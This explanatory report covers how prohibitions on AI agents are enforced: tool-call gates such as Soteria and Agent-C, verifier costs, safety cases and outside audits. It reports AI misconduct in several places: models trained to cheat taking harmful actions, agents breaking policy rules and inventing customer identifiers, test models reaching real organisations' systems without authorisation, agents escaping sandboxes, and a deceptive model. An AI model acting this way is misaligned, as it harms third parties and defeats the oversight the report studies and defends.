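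Flaws in training can make a model more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task, and it behaved worse than Anthropic's public models. When Anthropic froze changes to its real training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. A reviewer can inspect such environments, but finding no problems is weak evidence that the model will obey any particular prohibition.

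Written instructions are easier to check. The reviewer can confirm that the version the agent uses contains the sentence, but only tests can show whether the model obeys it. He and colleagues gave four models an airline's policy in plain language with nothing to enforce it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed every rule in 82 percent of the 50 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini in 64 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 58 percent. Unlike in the case of the false police tip, where the instructions omitted the action that mattered, these models sometimes broke rules that were in their instructions.

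The best models of late 2026 may do better, especially since He and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort where they could. Some of the violations were also harmless, such as breaking a rule that requires the agent to check whether any flights have been flown before it transfers a customer to a human.

A gate is code that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. The reviewer can read its rules, confirm that every tool call goes through it, and test it with forbidden calls without running the model. This is the strongest evidence of the three, because a working gate blocks a forbidden call however often the model proposes it.

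| Where the prohibition is | What a reviewer can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What training took place; how often the model performed the action in tests | Behaviour in situations nobody tested; the next version of the model |
| Written instructions | The wording, and that the model receives it | Whether the model obeys |
| External gate | The rules; that calls go through the gate; that it rejects forbidden calls | Actions no rule covers; facts the gate can't check |

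### One call through a rule-based gate

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, includes a gate of this kind. One of its rules is that the agent must confirm that no flight in a booking has been flown before it cancels the booking. In simplified notation:

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\;\exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\;\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; \text{booking}(c') = \text{booking}(c) \;\wedge\; \text{result}(c') = \text{true}$$

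Any call that cancels a booking must follow a call that checked the same booking and returned "true". The gate keeps a record of completed calls. When the model proposes a new call, the gate provisionally adds it to the record and tests whether the longer record breaks a rule.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel booking RES123:

| Call the model proposes | What the gate finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
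| Look up RES123 | No rule restricts this call | The call runs |
| Cancel RES123 | The record contains no check for flown flights | The gate blocks the call and returns a message naming the missing check |
| Check RES123 for flown flights | No rule restricts this call | The call runs and returns "true" |
| Cancel RES123 | An earlier check of the same booking returned "true" | The call runs |

Schneider's monitor would have halted the program at the second row. This gate rejects one call and lets the agent continue, so the customer still gets the cancellation. (The airline's other conditions, such as a limit on the age of some bookings, apply to the same call.)

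A reviewer can test this item without a language model by giving the gate a record and proposing a cancellation. The useful tests use records that almost meet the requirement, such as one in which the check was for another booking or returned "false". The gate should reject the cancellation in both cases.

The gate relies on the checking tool as the solar array's software relies on its break wires. If the tool wrongly returns "true", the gate allows the cancellation. Soteria's guarantees depend on the tools working as described, and Soteria stops the run if a result contradicts a tool's description.

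Blocking an agent's calls can't enforce a liveness property, such as Soteria's rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. Soteria instead checks for the read in the agent's plan before the run starts, and again in the record when the task ends. By then the file already exists, so the final check can only report that the read is missing.

### Results from four enforcement systems

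AgentSpec (2025) uses rules that each specify a triggering action, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the call. According to Dantas and colleagues, it prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that write code, eliminated hazardous actions by household agents and achieved full compliance in autonomous driving tests.

AgentSpec did less well when developers of rival systems tested it. Kamath and colleagues ran agents on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. With openly available models, agents followed all the rules in 38 percent of cases without a gate and 82 percent with AgentSpec. In the airline tests by He and colleagues, the figure with AgentSpec was 62 to 86 percent, depending on the model. The rival developers wrote AgentSpec's rules for these tests. Kamath and colleagues say that its language can't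 express conditions on the data a tool uses, such as who placed an order, so some of the rules may have been impossible to write in it.

Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. It translates the rules and the record of earlier calls into logic, and a solver tests whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C makes the model write something else. With openly available models, it can redo a single input to the call, but with most commercial models it has to reject the whole call and have the model try again. On τ-bench, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.

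*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict violations. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A gate that checks only for the violation would act at the ten-minute mark, when the robot might be far from the stove. ProbGuard uses records of past runs to estimate how likely the robot is to move from one state to another. It steps in when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a set threshold.

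In household tests, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed 80 percent as many tasks as it did without monitoring. Halting the agent at a stricter threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving tests, a threshold that produced no false alarms gave warnings as early as 15.84 seconds before a violation. These methods can help reduce risk, but some unsafe behaviour remained even at the strictest setting, so the results don't justify checking off an item that says the agent will never take a prohibited action.

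**Soteria**, published in November 2026, combines a gate with a plan. The model first writes a plan in a restricted programming language, and an automatic verifier checks whether any route through it would break a rule. If so, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. The agent can depart from the plan during the task, but the gate still checks every call. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for an alternative.

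He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks in three sets, covering airline tasks, shop tasks, and file and document tasks. They recorded no violations with Soteria. No other system they tested exceeded 93 percent compliance with any model on any of the three sets. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88 percent of the airline tasks and 90.4 percent of the shop tasks within the rules. The best results from the other methods with that model were 56 and 46.5 percent.

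With verified plans but no gate, GPT-5.4-mini complied in 80 percent of airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58 percent. Adding the gate raised both to 100 percent.

Soteria's advantage in completed tasks is less consistent. He and colleagues ran the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing fewer attempts at planning. Soteria completed an average of 50.8 percent of tasks within the rules and AgentSpec 48 percent, with overlapping margins of error. On the file and document jobs, Opus 4.6 finished fewer tasks with Soteria (18.6 percent) than without a gate (30.2 percent). But only 11.6 percent of the ungated runs both finished the task and followed the rules, so Soteria was ahead on that measure.

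### What "no violations" covers

Agent-C and Soteria both report perfect compliance. The gate blocks calls that break the written rules, and the score counts violations of those same rules, so a gate that works will score 100 percent. The result is good evidence that the gate has no serious bugs, but it can't show that the rules cover every harmful action. He and colleagues wrote 98 rules for their three sets of tasks, then corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results.

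One of their own examples shows how a harmful sequence of actions could comply with the rules. The airline lets customers cancel business-class bookings but restricts cancellation of cheaper ones. An agent without a gate upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the booking, which the policy wasn't meant to allow. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had skipped the check for flown flights. However, none of the 24 published airline rules forbids the upgrade itself. If the agent had run the check and looked up the booking again after upgrading it, the gate would apparently have allowed the cancellation.

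Other gaps come from translating the policy into formulas. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula accepts either amount in either case, so an agent could pay the higher rate for a delay without violating the formula.

Rules can also block harmless actions. One rule is meant to stop the agent from deleting important files through the terminal. As published, it rejects any command that contains both "rm", the name of the delete command, and a file ending such as ".csv". It would block a program named transform.py from reading a .csv file, because "transform" contains "rm".

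### The verifier tax

Blocking a forbidden tool call doesn't complete the customer's task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents completed tasks without breaking a rule when a verifier could reject their calls. It tested two small, openly available models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs.

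In the simplest set-up, the model's calls ran unchecked. The other two set-ups added a planning step and a verifier, which was the same language model with a different prompt. In one of them, the verifier's prompt also listed the policy rules. The verifier could reject a call and explain why, and the model could then revise it. After three rejected attempts in one turn, the system accepted the last one anyway.

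For GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of the non-compliant calls. Yet in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, set-up and type of task, the agent completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and without a violation. The table compares runs without a verifier and runs in which the verifier had the policy rules:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
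|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was just as low without the verifier, so the verifier wasn't the reason. But the set-ups with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax.

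The paper attributes most of the violations to invented identifiers. In one shop task, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent made up a name and postcode. The test system accepted them, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. By the paper's breakdown, 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs contained a violation of this type.

That figure is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1 percent. In the two set-ups with a verifier, it intervened in only half of this model's 690 shop runs, so it must have let many of the invented identifiers through. The interception rate probably covers only the kinds of violation the verifier could recognise. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the language model with code that rejects any identifier that didn't appear in an earlier tool result.

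They also conclude that agents recover poorly after a rejection. Agents completed 18.7 percent of the tasks in which the verifier had rejected a call, compared with 21.3 percent of those with no rejections or errors. This small difference suggests that the models were weak at the tasks to begin with. Some rejections worked as intended. When one agent tried to change a flight without verifying the customer's identity, the verifier rejected the call, and the agent then asked for the customer's details and completed the task safely.

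Accepting the last proposal after three rejections made little difference here, since it happened in only 28 runs. But a reviewer should not tick a prohibition that relies on this verifier, because an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden call will eventually have it accepted.

### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims about agent safety using GRADE, a scale from medical research. They gave the evidence for the verifier tax the lowest grade, "very low", which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. Only one study had measured the tax, on one benchmark, and that study gave no margin of error for its main figures. They word the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the rate of safe completion), but the study's results show no such reduction.

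Six other claims received the lowest grade, including the claim that enforcing rules as the agent runs achieves 100 percent compliance in narrow settings. A mathematical proof shows that Agent-C returns only calls that comply with the rules, so the uncertainty is more about whether the results would hold outside a simulated shop and airline.

Soteria's results came after the survey's main search and are more encouraging about safe completion. When agents already had verified plans, adding the gate raised the share of airline tasks completed within the rules from 50 to 60 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38 to 62 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. AgentSpec, which blocks calls without offering a plan, raised safe completion on airline tasks for three of the four models but lowered it slightly or moderately on shop tasks for all four. Whether blocking helps therefore seems to depend on the task and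 on what the agent can do after a call is blocked.

This is not a direct test of the earlier finding, because He and colleagues used stronger models, a newer version of the benchmark, and a different definition of violations. Sah and colleagues count an invented customer name as a violation, but Soteria's published authentication rules for the shop require only that the agent look up a customer before changing an order. An agent that invented a name could satisfy those rules, so the two studies could score the same run differently.

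### A restriction that existed only in the prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic found that one of its written restrictions didn't match the system it described. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models attempted security exercises with fictional targets. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left internet access open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the test environment.

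Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise.

A reviewer checking the item "the model has no internet access" could have found that exact statement in the prompt and ticked the item. The prompt would not have revealed the mistake, because the network was supposed to block access.

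A network check before the run would have revealed that the misconfigured machines had an open route to the internet. A script on each machine the model could use would try to contact an outside server that the testers control, and the item would fail if the server replied. Anthropic says, more cautiously, that validating all internet paths beforehand would have helped surface the problem sooner.

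Reading transcripts afterwards was a much less efficient way to find the problem. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of the six.

The network check covers only the machines and connection types that the script tries, and only the configuration at that moment. It can't show that a closed environment will stay closed. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, where a simple connection test would probably have passed.

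Another weakness of the sentence in the prompt, "You do not have internet access", was that it didn't prohibit anything. It describes the environment, and when the description is false, it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In its follow-up of August 31, Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the network turns out to be open.

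Training provided some protection, but not reliably. The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Another correctly identified its target as a real system and continued, and the third reasoned its way to the false conclusion that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

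Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one defence, the configuration of the environment. It now requires a check of that configuration before every evaluation and has added a monitor that can block a suspicious call, end the task and alert a person. It also asks its partners to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

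## From a completed checklist to a claim that the system is safe

Suppose a team has forty items on its checklist and a tick beside each one. To conclude that the system is safe enough for its intended use, the team needs five premises:

1. The list covers every serious hazard.
2. Each item correctly states what must not happen.
3. Each block works as built.
4. The blocks work together.
5. All of this stays true while the system is in use.

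The ticked items are mainly evidence for the third of the five premises. The team has to support the other four in some other way, and critics can object to all five.

### Objections to the five premises

A reviewer can't find a missing hazard by inspecting the items on the list. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study of the argument behind aircraft software rules, gives this example of an assumption: a claim that engineers have eliminated all identified hazards may rely on their having identified all credible ones. A team can still limit the damage from hazards it has missed. A fence, for example, protects people from robot arm movements that nobody listed. This is less reassuring for an AI agent with a terminal and an internet connection, because there are far fewer limits on what the agent could affect.

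**Wording.** A checklist item and its test are usually written from the same sentence, so a mistake in that sentence affects both and the test still passes. Trying the item on scenarios, as Schneider advises, catches more of these mistakes if the person who writes the scenarios has read the hazard report but not the item. This helps with ambiguous wording, but not if the hazard report is wrong.

People who review a block miss faults, and n trials without a failure show only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. But the premise that each block works is the one engineers can support best, because they can keep a block small enough to verify thoroughly and add a second one that relies on different evidence.

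**Interactions.** Each block can work alone and fail in combination, as in Waymo's school-bus recall, where one rule released a hold that another had imposed. A good defence is to design the rules so that none can cancel another. Let Aᵢ be the set of actions that rule i permits. If the software may perform only actions that every rule permits, the permitted set is

$$A = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_{40}$$

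Adding a rule can only remove actions from the set of permitted actions, so no rule can permit an action that another forbids. But the rules can together forbid every action, as they do when the delivery drone has a nearly flat battery and a person underneath it, so the team still has to look for such conflicts.

**Continued validity.** Software, surroundings and staff all change after the review. The usual response is to claim less, such as "release 2.3.1 is safe in this cell, with these operators, until one of them changes". This narrower claim is much easier to defend, but somebody has to notice each change and renew it.

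### How doubt accumulates over forty ticks

Suppose each tick has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all forty are right is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$$

The chance that at least one tick is wrong is therefore about one in three. To be 99 percent sure that the whole list is correct, the team would need an error rate of no more than about one tick in 4,000.

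Mistakes in ticks often have a common cause, however. One simulator may have produced all forty test logs, so a wrong setting could invalidate every one of them. Let s be the chance of a shared cause that makes all forty ticks wrong. If each tick still has a 99 percent chance of being right overall, the chance that they are all right becomes

$$\frac{0.99^{40}}{(1-s)^{39}}$$

The table also gives the chance that two particular ticks are both wrong, which matters when two blocks guard against the same hazard.

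| Source of the 1 percent error | All forty ticks right | Two particular ticks both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes only | 67% | 1 in 10,000 |
| About half from a shared cause (s = 0.005) | 81% | 1 in 200 |
| Entirely from a shared cause (s = 0.01) | 99% | 1 in 100 |

The average number of wrong ticks is 0.4 in every row. Mistakes that share a cause tend to occur together. This makes a list with no wrong ticks more likely, but it also makes it more likely that both protections against a hazard are missing. A team that quoted only the middle column would conclude that relying on one simulator had made its system safer.

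With 99 percent confidence in each tick on a 40-item checklist, the chance that every tick is right lies between 60 and 99 percent, depending on how often mistakes occur together. It would be 60 percent if they never did.

All this assumes that the 1 percent already includes the shared cause. Reviewers who judge items one at a time may leave that cause out. If there is an additional 5 percent chance that the simulator is wrong, the 67 percent falls to 64 percent, and the chance that both of two protections are missing rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20.

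None of these figures is the probability of an accident. If the robot arm's gate item is wrong, someone still has to walk in at a dangerous moment before anyone gets hurt. The figures also don't account for doubt about the argument's other premises. A team that is 90 percent confident that its list covers every serious hazard can't be more than 90 percent confident in the whole argument, even if every tick is certain to be correct.

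### The unstated argument in DO-178C

Civil aviation has long used completed objectives to judge safety. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, goes back to a 1982 document. It assigns software to levels A to E according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. For each level except E, the developer shows the certifying authority that the software meets a set of objectives.

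DO-178C doesn't set out an argument that meeting the objectives makes software safe enough. Holloway and Graydon, who worked at NASA, reconstructed one from the text and a companion document. They wrote down the argument before evaluating it, to avoid replacing the committee's reasoning with their own. For Level D, the least critical level with objectives, it looks roughly like this:

- **Conclusion:** The software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
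- **First premise:** The software's high-level requirements correctly develop the requirements for the whole system. The evidence is that they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced back to them.
- **Second premise:** The finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. It has to comply with them, cope with abnormal conditions and be compatible with the computer that will run it. Any separation between parts of the software must hold, and its configuration data must be correct.
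- **Assumption:** A separate safety process has assessed the system and its hazards.

A second argument concerns how much confidence to place in the first. It covers planning, verification quality, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the certifying authority.

Holloway and Graydon also looked for warrants, the reasons each set of premises is enough for its conclusion, and often found none. For the first premise, they had to write a warrant that amounts to "showing these things is sufficient for Level D". The committee may have had good reasons, but because they aren't stated, a developer who wants to replace one form of evidence with another can't check the replacement against them.

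The assumption about a separate safety process matters more for checklists of prohibitions. DO-178C leaves other people to establish the first of the five premises and much of the second. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that work is inadequate. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor, as its requirements allowed. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Better proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

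A company that copied the objectives for an AI agent without setting up a safety process would lack the part of the argument that connects correct software to safety.

### Prescriptive standards and safety cases

A prescriptive standard specifies the objectives, and sometimes the methods, in advance. Under the main alternative, the regulator sets broad goals and the developer argues in a safety case that the system meets them.

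Supporters of safety cases object that following a good process doesn't guarantee a good product. For example, a record that the team held every planned review doesn't establish whether the solar array can deploy early. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between process and product, and propose narrowing it with an explicit argument about the software itself.

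This is partly a criticism of the particular lists software engineers use. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons*, a set of slides, notes that standards in older branches of engineering are highly prescriptive about the product, defining the properties to measure and sometimes the exact method of analysis. Software standards tend to be generic and focus on the process. By that comparison, an item that specifies how quickly a motor must lose power is closer to good engineering practice than one that requires a plan for testing the motor.

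*Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, 2013) compares the two approaches by working out how each would apply to the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system. It concludes that they can complement each other, and that an explicit argument is valuable even under a prescriptive standard because it explains how the evidence supports safety. The comparison is a worked example by researchers who had helped to develop safety cases, not an experiment in which two teams built the system and the dangerous faults in each version were counted. It is therefore better evidence about what each method records than about which produces safer brakes.

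Britain's nuclear regulation already combines safety cases with compliance with standards. According to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, operators must produce safety cases under broad, non-prescriptive rules, but the regulator's principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards where reliability depends significantly on software.

Prescriptive lists have advantages that their critics sometimes understate. A developer knows before starting what evidence the reviewer will want. Two products that meet the same objectives are easier to compare than two products defended by safety cases with different structures. A fixed requirement also leaves less room for argument. If the rule requires 100 percent coverage and the tests reach 97, the item fails. In a safety case, the developer could argue that the missing 3 percent is harmless. The argument might be right,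 but if it is wrong, the reviewer has to find the flaw.

DO-178C is also more flexible than its reputation suggests. Holloway and Graydon were surprised to find that almost none of the activities it describes belonged in the argument. Developers may propose alternative activities to the certifying authority, so the list mostly specifies what they must show.

The other main point in its favour is the safety record of airliners, which have depended on software for decades. Investigators have traced very few serious accidents to code that failed to meet its requirements. DO-178C probably deserves part of the credit, but so do backup systems, trained pilots and the practice of investigating accidents and changing designs afterwards. A robotaxi company that adopted only the list could not expect the same results.

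### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod fleet.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's description of the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the case became a paperwork exercise. In a later speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas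 UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that the outsourced work had produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks.

The review found that the contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". A plain checklist with one line per hazard might have made these gaps harder to overlook, since about 70 percent of the lines would have been unticked.

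Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for the second version of the case exceeded £3 million and that the exercise diverted resources from managing safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes the review's judgement that the case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename it "risk case", presumably so that the name would no longer imply that the system was safe. A presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. The new name was among the four it rejected.

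Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports this and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also points out that most papers on safety cases offer opinions or instructions, with little data on whether the method works.

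Nimrod shows that having to write a safety argument isn't enough to make people think critically about a system they already trust. But it is only one failure, so we can't infer from it how often safety cases fail.

### Searching for reasons the argument could fail

Rushby and Bloomfield largely accept the point about confirmation bias. In their version of the method, Assurance 2.0, a case's writers and reviewers must look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not follow. They investigate each defeater and record what they find. They may refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept a small remaining doubt and explain why. The case is ready when they can find no credible new doubt that would change the decision. *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* (Varadarajan, Rushby and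 colleagues, 2024) presents related work from a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

This answers Leveson's objection better than a promise to be open-minded, because a reviewer can check which doubts the team considered. But a team can record twenty weak doubts and refute them all. The method needs people who know the system well enough to think of serious objections and who won't suffer for raising them.

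The robot arm's gate item shows what a small argument of this kind adds. The original item forbade the motors to draw power once the gate had been open for more than half a second. Here is the item as part of a safety case, using Holloway and Graydon's terms:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The arm does not hit anyone who walks in through the gate |
| Context | Controller release 2.3.1; one arm and one gate; a fence that people can't climb or reach through |
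| Premise 1 | The motors lose power within half a second of the gate opening. Evidence: the code review, the log of 40 gate openings and the test with the cable unplugged |
| Premise 2 | The brakes then stop the arm within 0.4 seconds, even at top speed with the heaviest box. Evidence: none yet |
| Premise 3 | Nobody can reach the arm within 0.9 seconds of opening the gate. Evidence: none yet |
| Warrant | An arm that has stopped before a person reaches it, and stays stopped, can't hit them |
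| Assumption | Nobody is still inside when the gate closes and the arm restarts |
| Defeaters to investigate | Somebody tapes down the switch; the brakes wear out; a person runs; the arm drops its box |

The ticked item is now evidence for the first premise, but there is no evidence for the other two. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.44 metres in 0.9 seconds. If the gate is only a metre from the area the arm can reach, the person could get there before the arm stops, even though the original item passes every test.

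The assumption is doubtful too, because a technician could step inside and a colleague could close the gate behind them. The team could add a checklist item requiring someone to press a restart button outside the fence, placed where the whole cell is visible.

Writing the argument took more work than ticking the item, and reading forty such arguments would take a reviewer much longer. It makes sense to begin with hazards that could kill someone. The arguments can then supply precise new checklist items, which are quicker to recheck after each release.

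### When a check becomes a form to fill in

A tick is useful evidence only if the reviewer would have refused it had the block been missing. Suppose that 90 percent of items are satisfied before the review, and that the reviewer ticks all of those. If the reviewer also refuses a fraction d of the unsatisfied items, the chance that a ticked item is satisfied is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1(1-d)}$$

If we are 90 percent confident that an item is satisfied, a tick from a reviewer who catches 80 percent of unsatisfied items raises our confidence to 98 percent. A tick from a reviewer who catches 10 percent raises it only to 91 percent, and a tick from one who ticks everything leaves it at 90 percent, although all three could submit identical forms.

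Incentives affect d. A reviewer who refuses to tick an item can delay a launch, and colleagues notice the delay at once. A wrong tick may do no harm for years, and any harm may then fall on people the reviewer has never met. If managers count completed items, the reviewer has even less reason to refuse.

The Nimrod is the clearest documented example, although the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway may have mattered more than any reward. Ontario's surgical checklists give weaker evidence. Their recorded use was almost complete and patients' outcomes changed little, but nobody observed whether staff carried out the steps. According to Human Factors 101, Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in Britain, warned that safety cases were "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

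A team can measure d by having someone outside the review use a test copy of the software to plant a few items whose blocks are missing, then count how many the reviewers refuse. The share of items refused on first submission is an indicator that takes less work to obtain. If reviewers have never refused an item, the engineers' work may be excellent, but a few planted faults would help show whether the reviewers are attentive.

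### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began adopting safety cases in 2026, after a July incident in which its agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, calls them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

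According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. They call for arguments about whether training encourages bad behaviour, whether the model could escape its isolated environment, and whether monitors would notice misbehaviour.

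Some of the procedure resembles Rushby and Bloomfield's search for defeaters. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news article, that a different team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Safety also counts in leaders' performance reviews, which could offset some of the pressure to approve.

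OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Those tests may have been unrelated to a formal safety case, but approvals carry more weight when the process behind them can also stop a release.

It is less clear whether people can dissent freely. After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme, they wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. If they are right, people writing dissent reports may hold back their most serious objections, and outsiders reading the reports couldn't tell.

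In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is about enumerating the remaining risks, which is the coverage problem again.

An auditor with enough access could confirm some parts of such a case much more firmly than others:

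| Claim in the case | What an auditor could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the argument's authorship wrote a dissent and the team answered it | Read both documents and interview the people involved | Whether the writer left out serious doubts |
| Training pauses if nobody answers a priority alert in time | Trigger an alert, leave it unanswered and watch the run | Whether the monitor raises an alert when it should |
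| The model can't reach the internet | Test the network and have other models attack the barriers | Routes that nobody tried |
| Training didn't encourage the model to undermine its safeguards | Examine training tasks and test versions of the model from different stages | Behaviour in untested situations, or behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |

The first two rows are like ordinary checklist items. The last row is closer to the claim people care about most, but the evidence for it is much weaker. That is a reason to rely on several layers of protection, as OpenAI now says it does.

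One benefit of writing the argument down is that reviewers have more reasoning to examine and dispute than a completed checklist alone would give them. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker says that reviewers of an earlier safety case about misaligned AI disagreed with some details but agreed that the case had shown the risk to be very low.

### What the outside assessors can see

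In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the agreements also support OpenAI's commitment, made under an accord with the White House, to independent assessments.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine several models, selected tests of the models' behaviour, and safety-case documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report, though OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI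 Foundation's board.

Under these terms, Transluce can find weaknesses in the tests it sees, but it can't tell the public whether the safety case for an unreleased model holds up, and such models may be the most capable. Transluce says it will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know about some of the gaps.

Apollo Research has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo may need to do so soon, because its head of research has complained that OpenAI narrowed the scope to "one part of one model's training", as reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

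Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over access and, in many cases, over which assessors and staff take part. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. A company that chooses the evidence for its own assessment can influence the result without influencing the assessor's opinions, although some control is reasonable to protect secrets and check for conflicts of interest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

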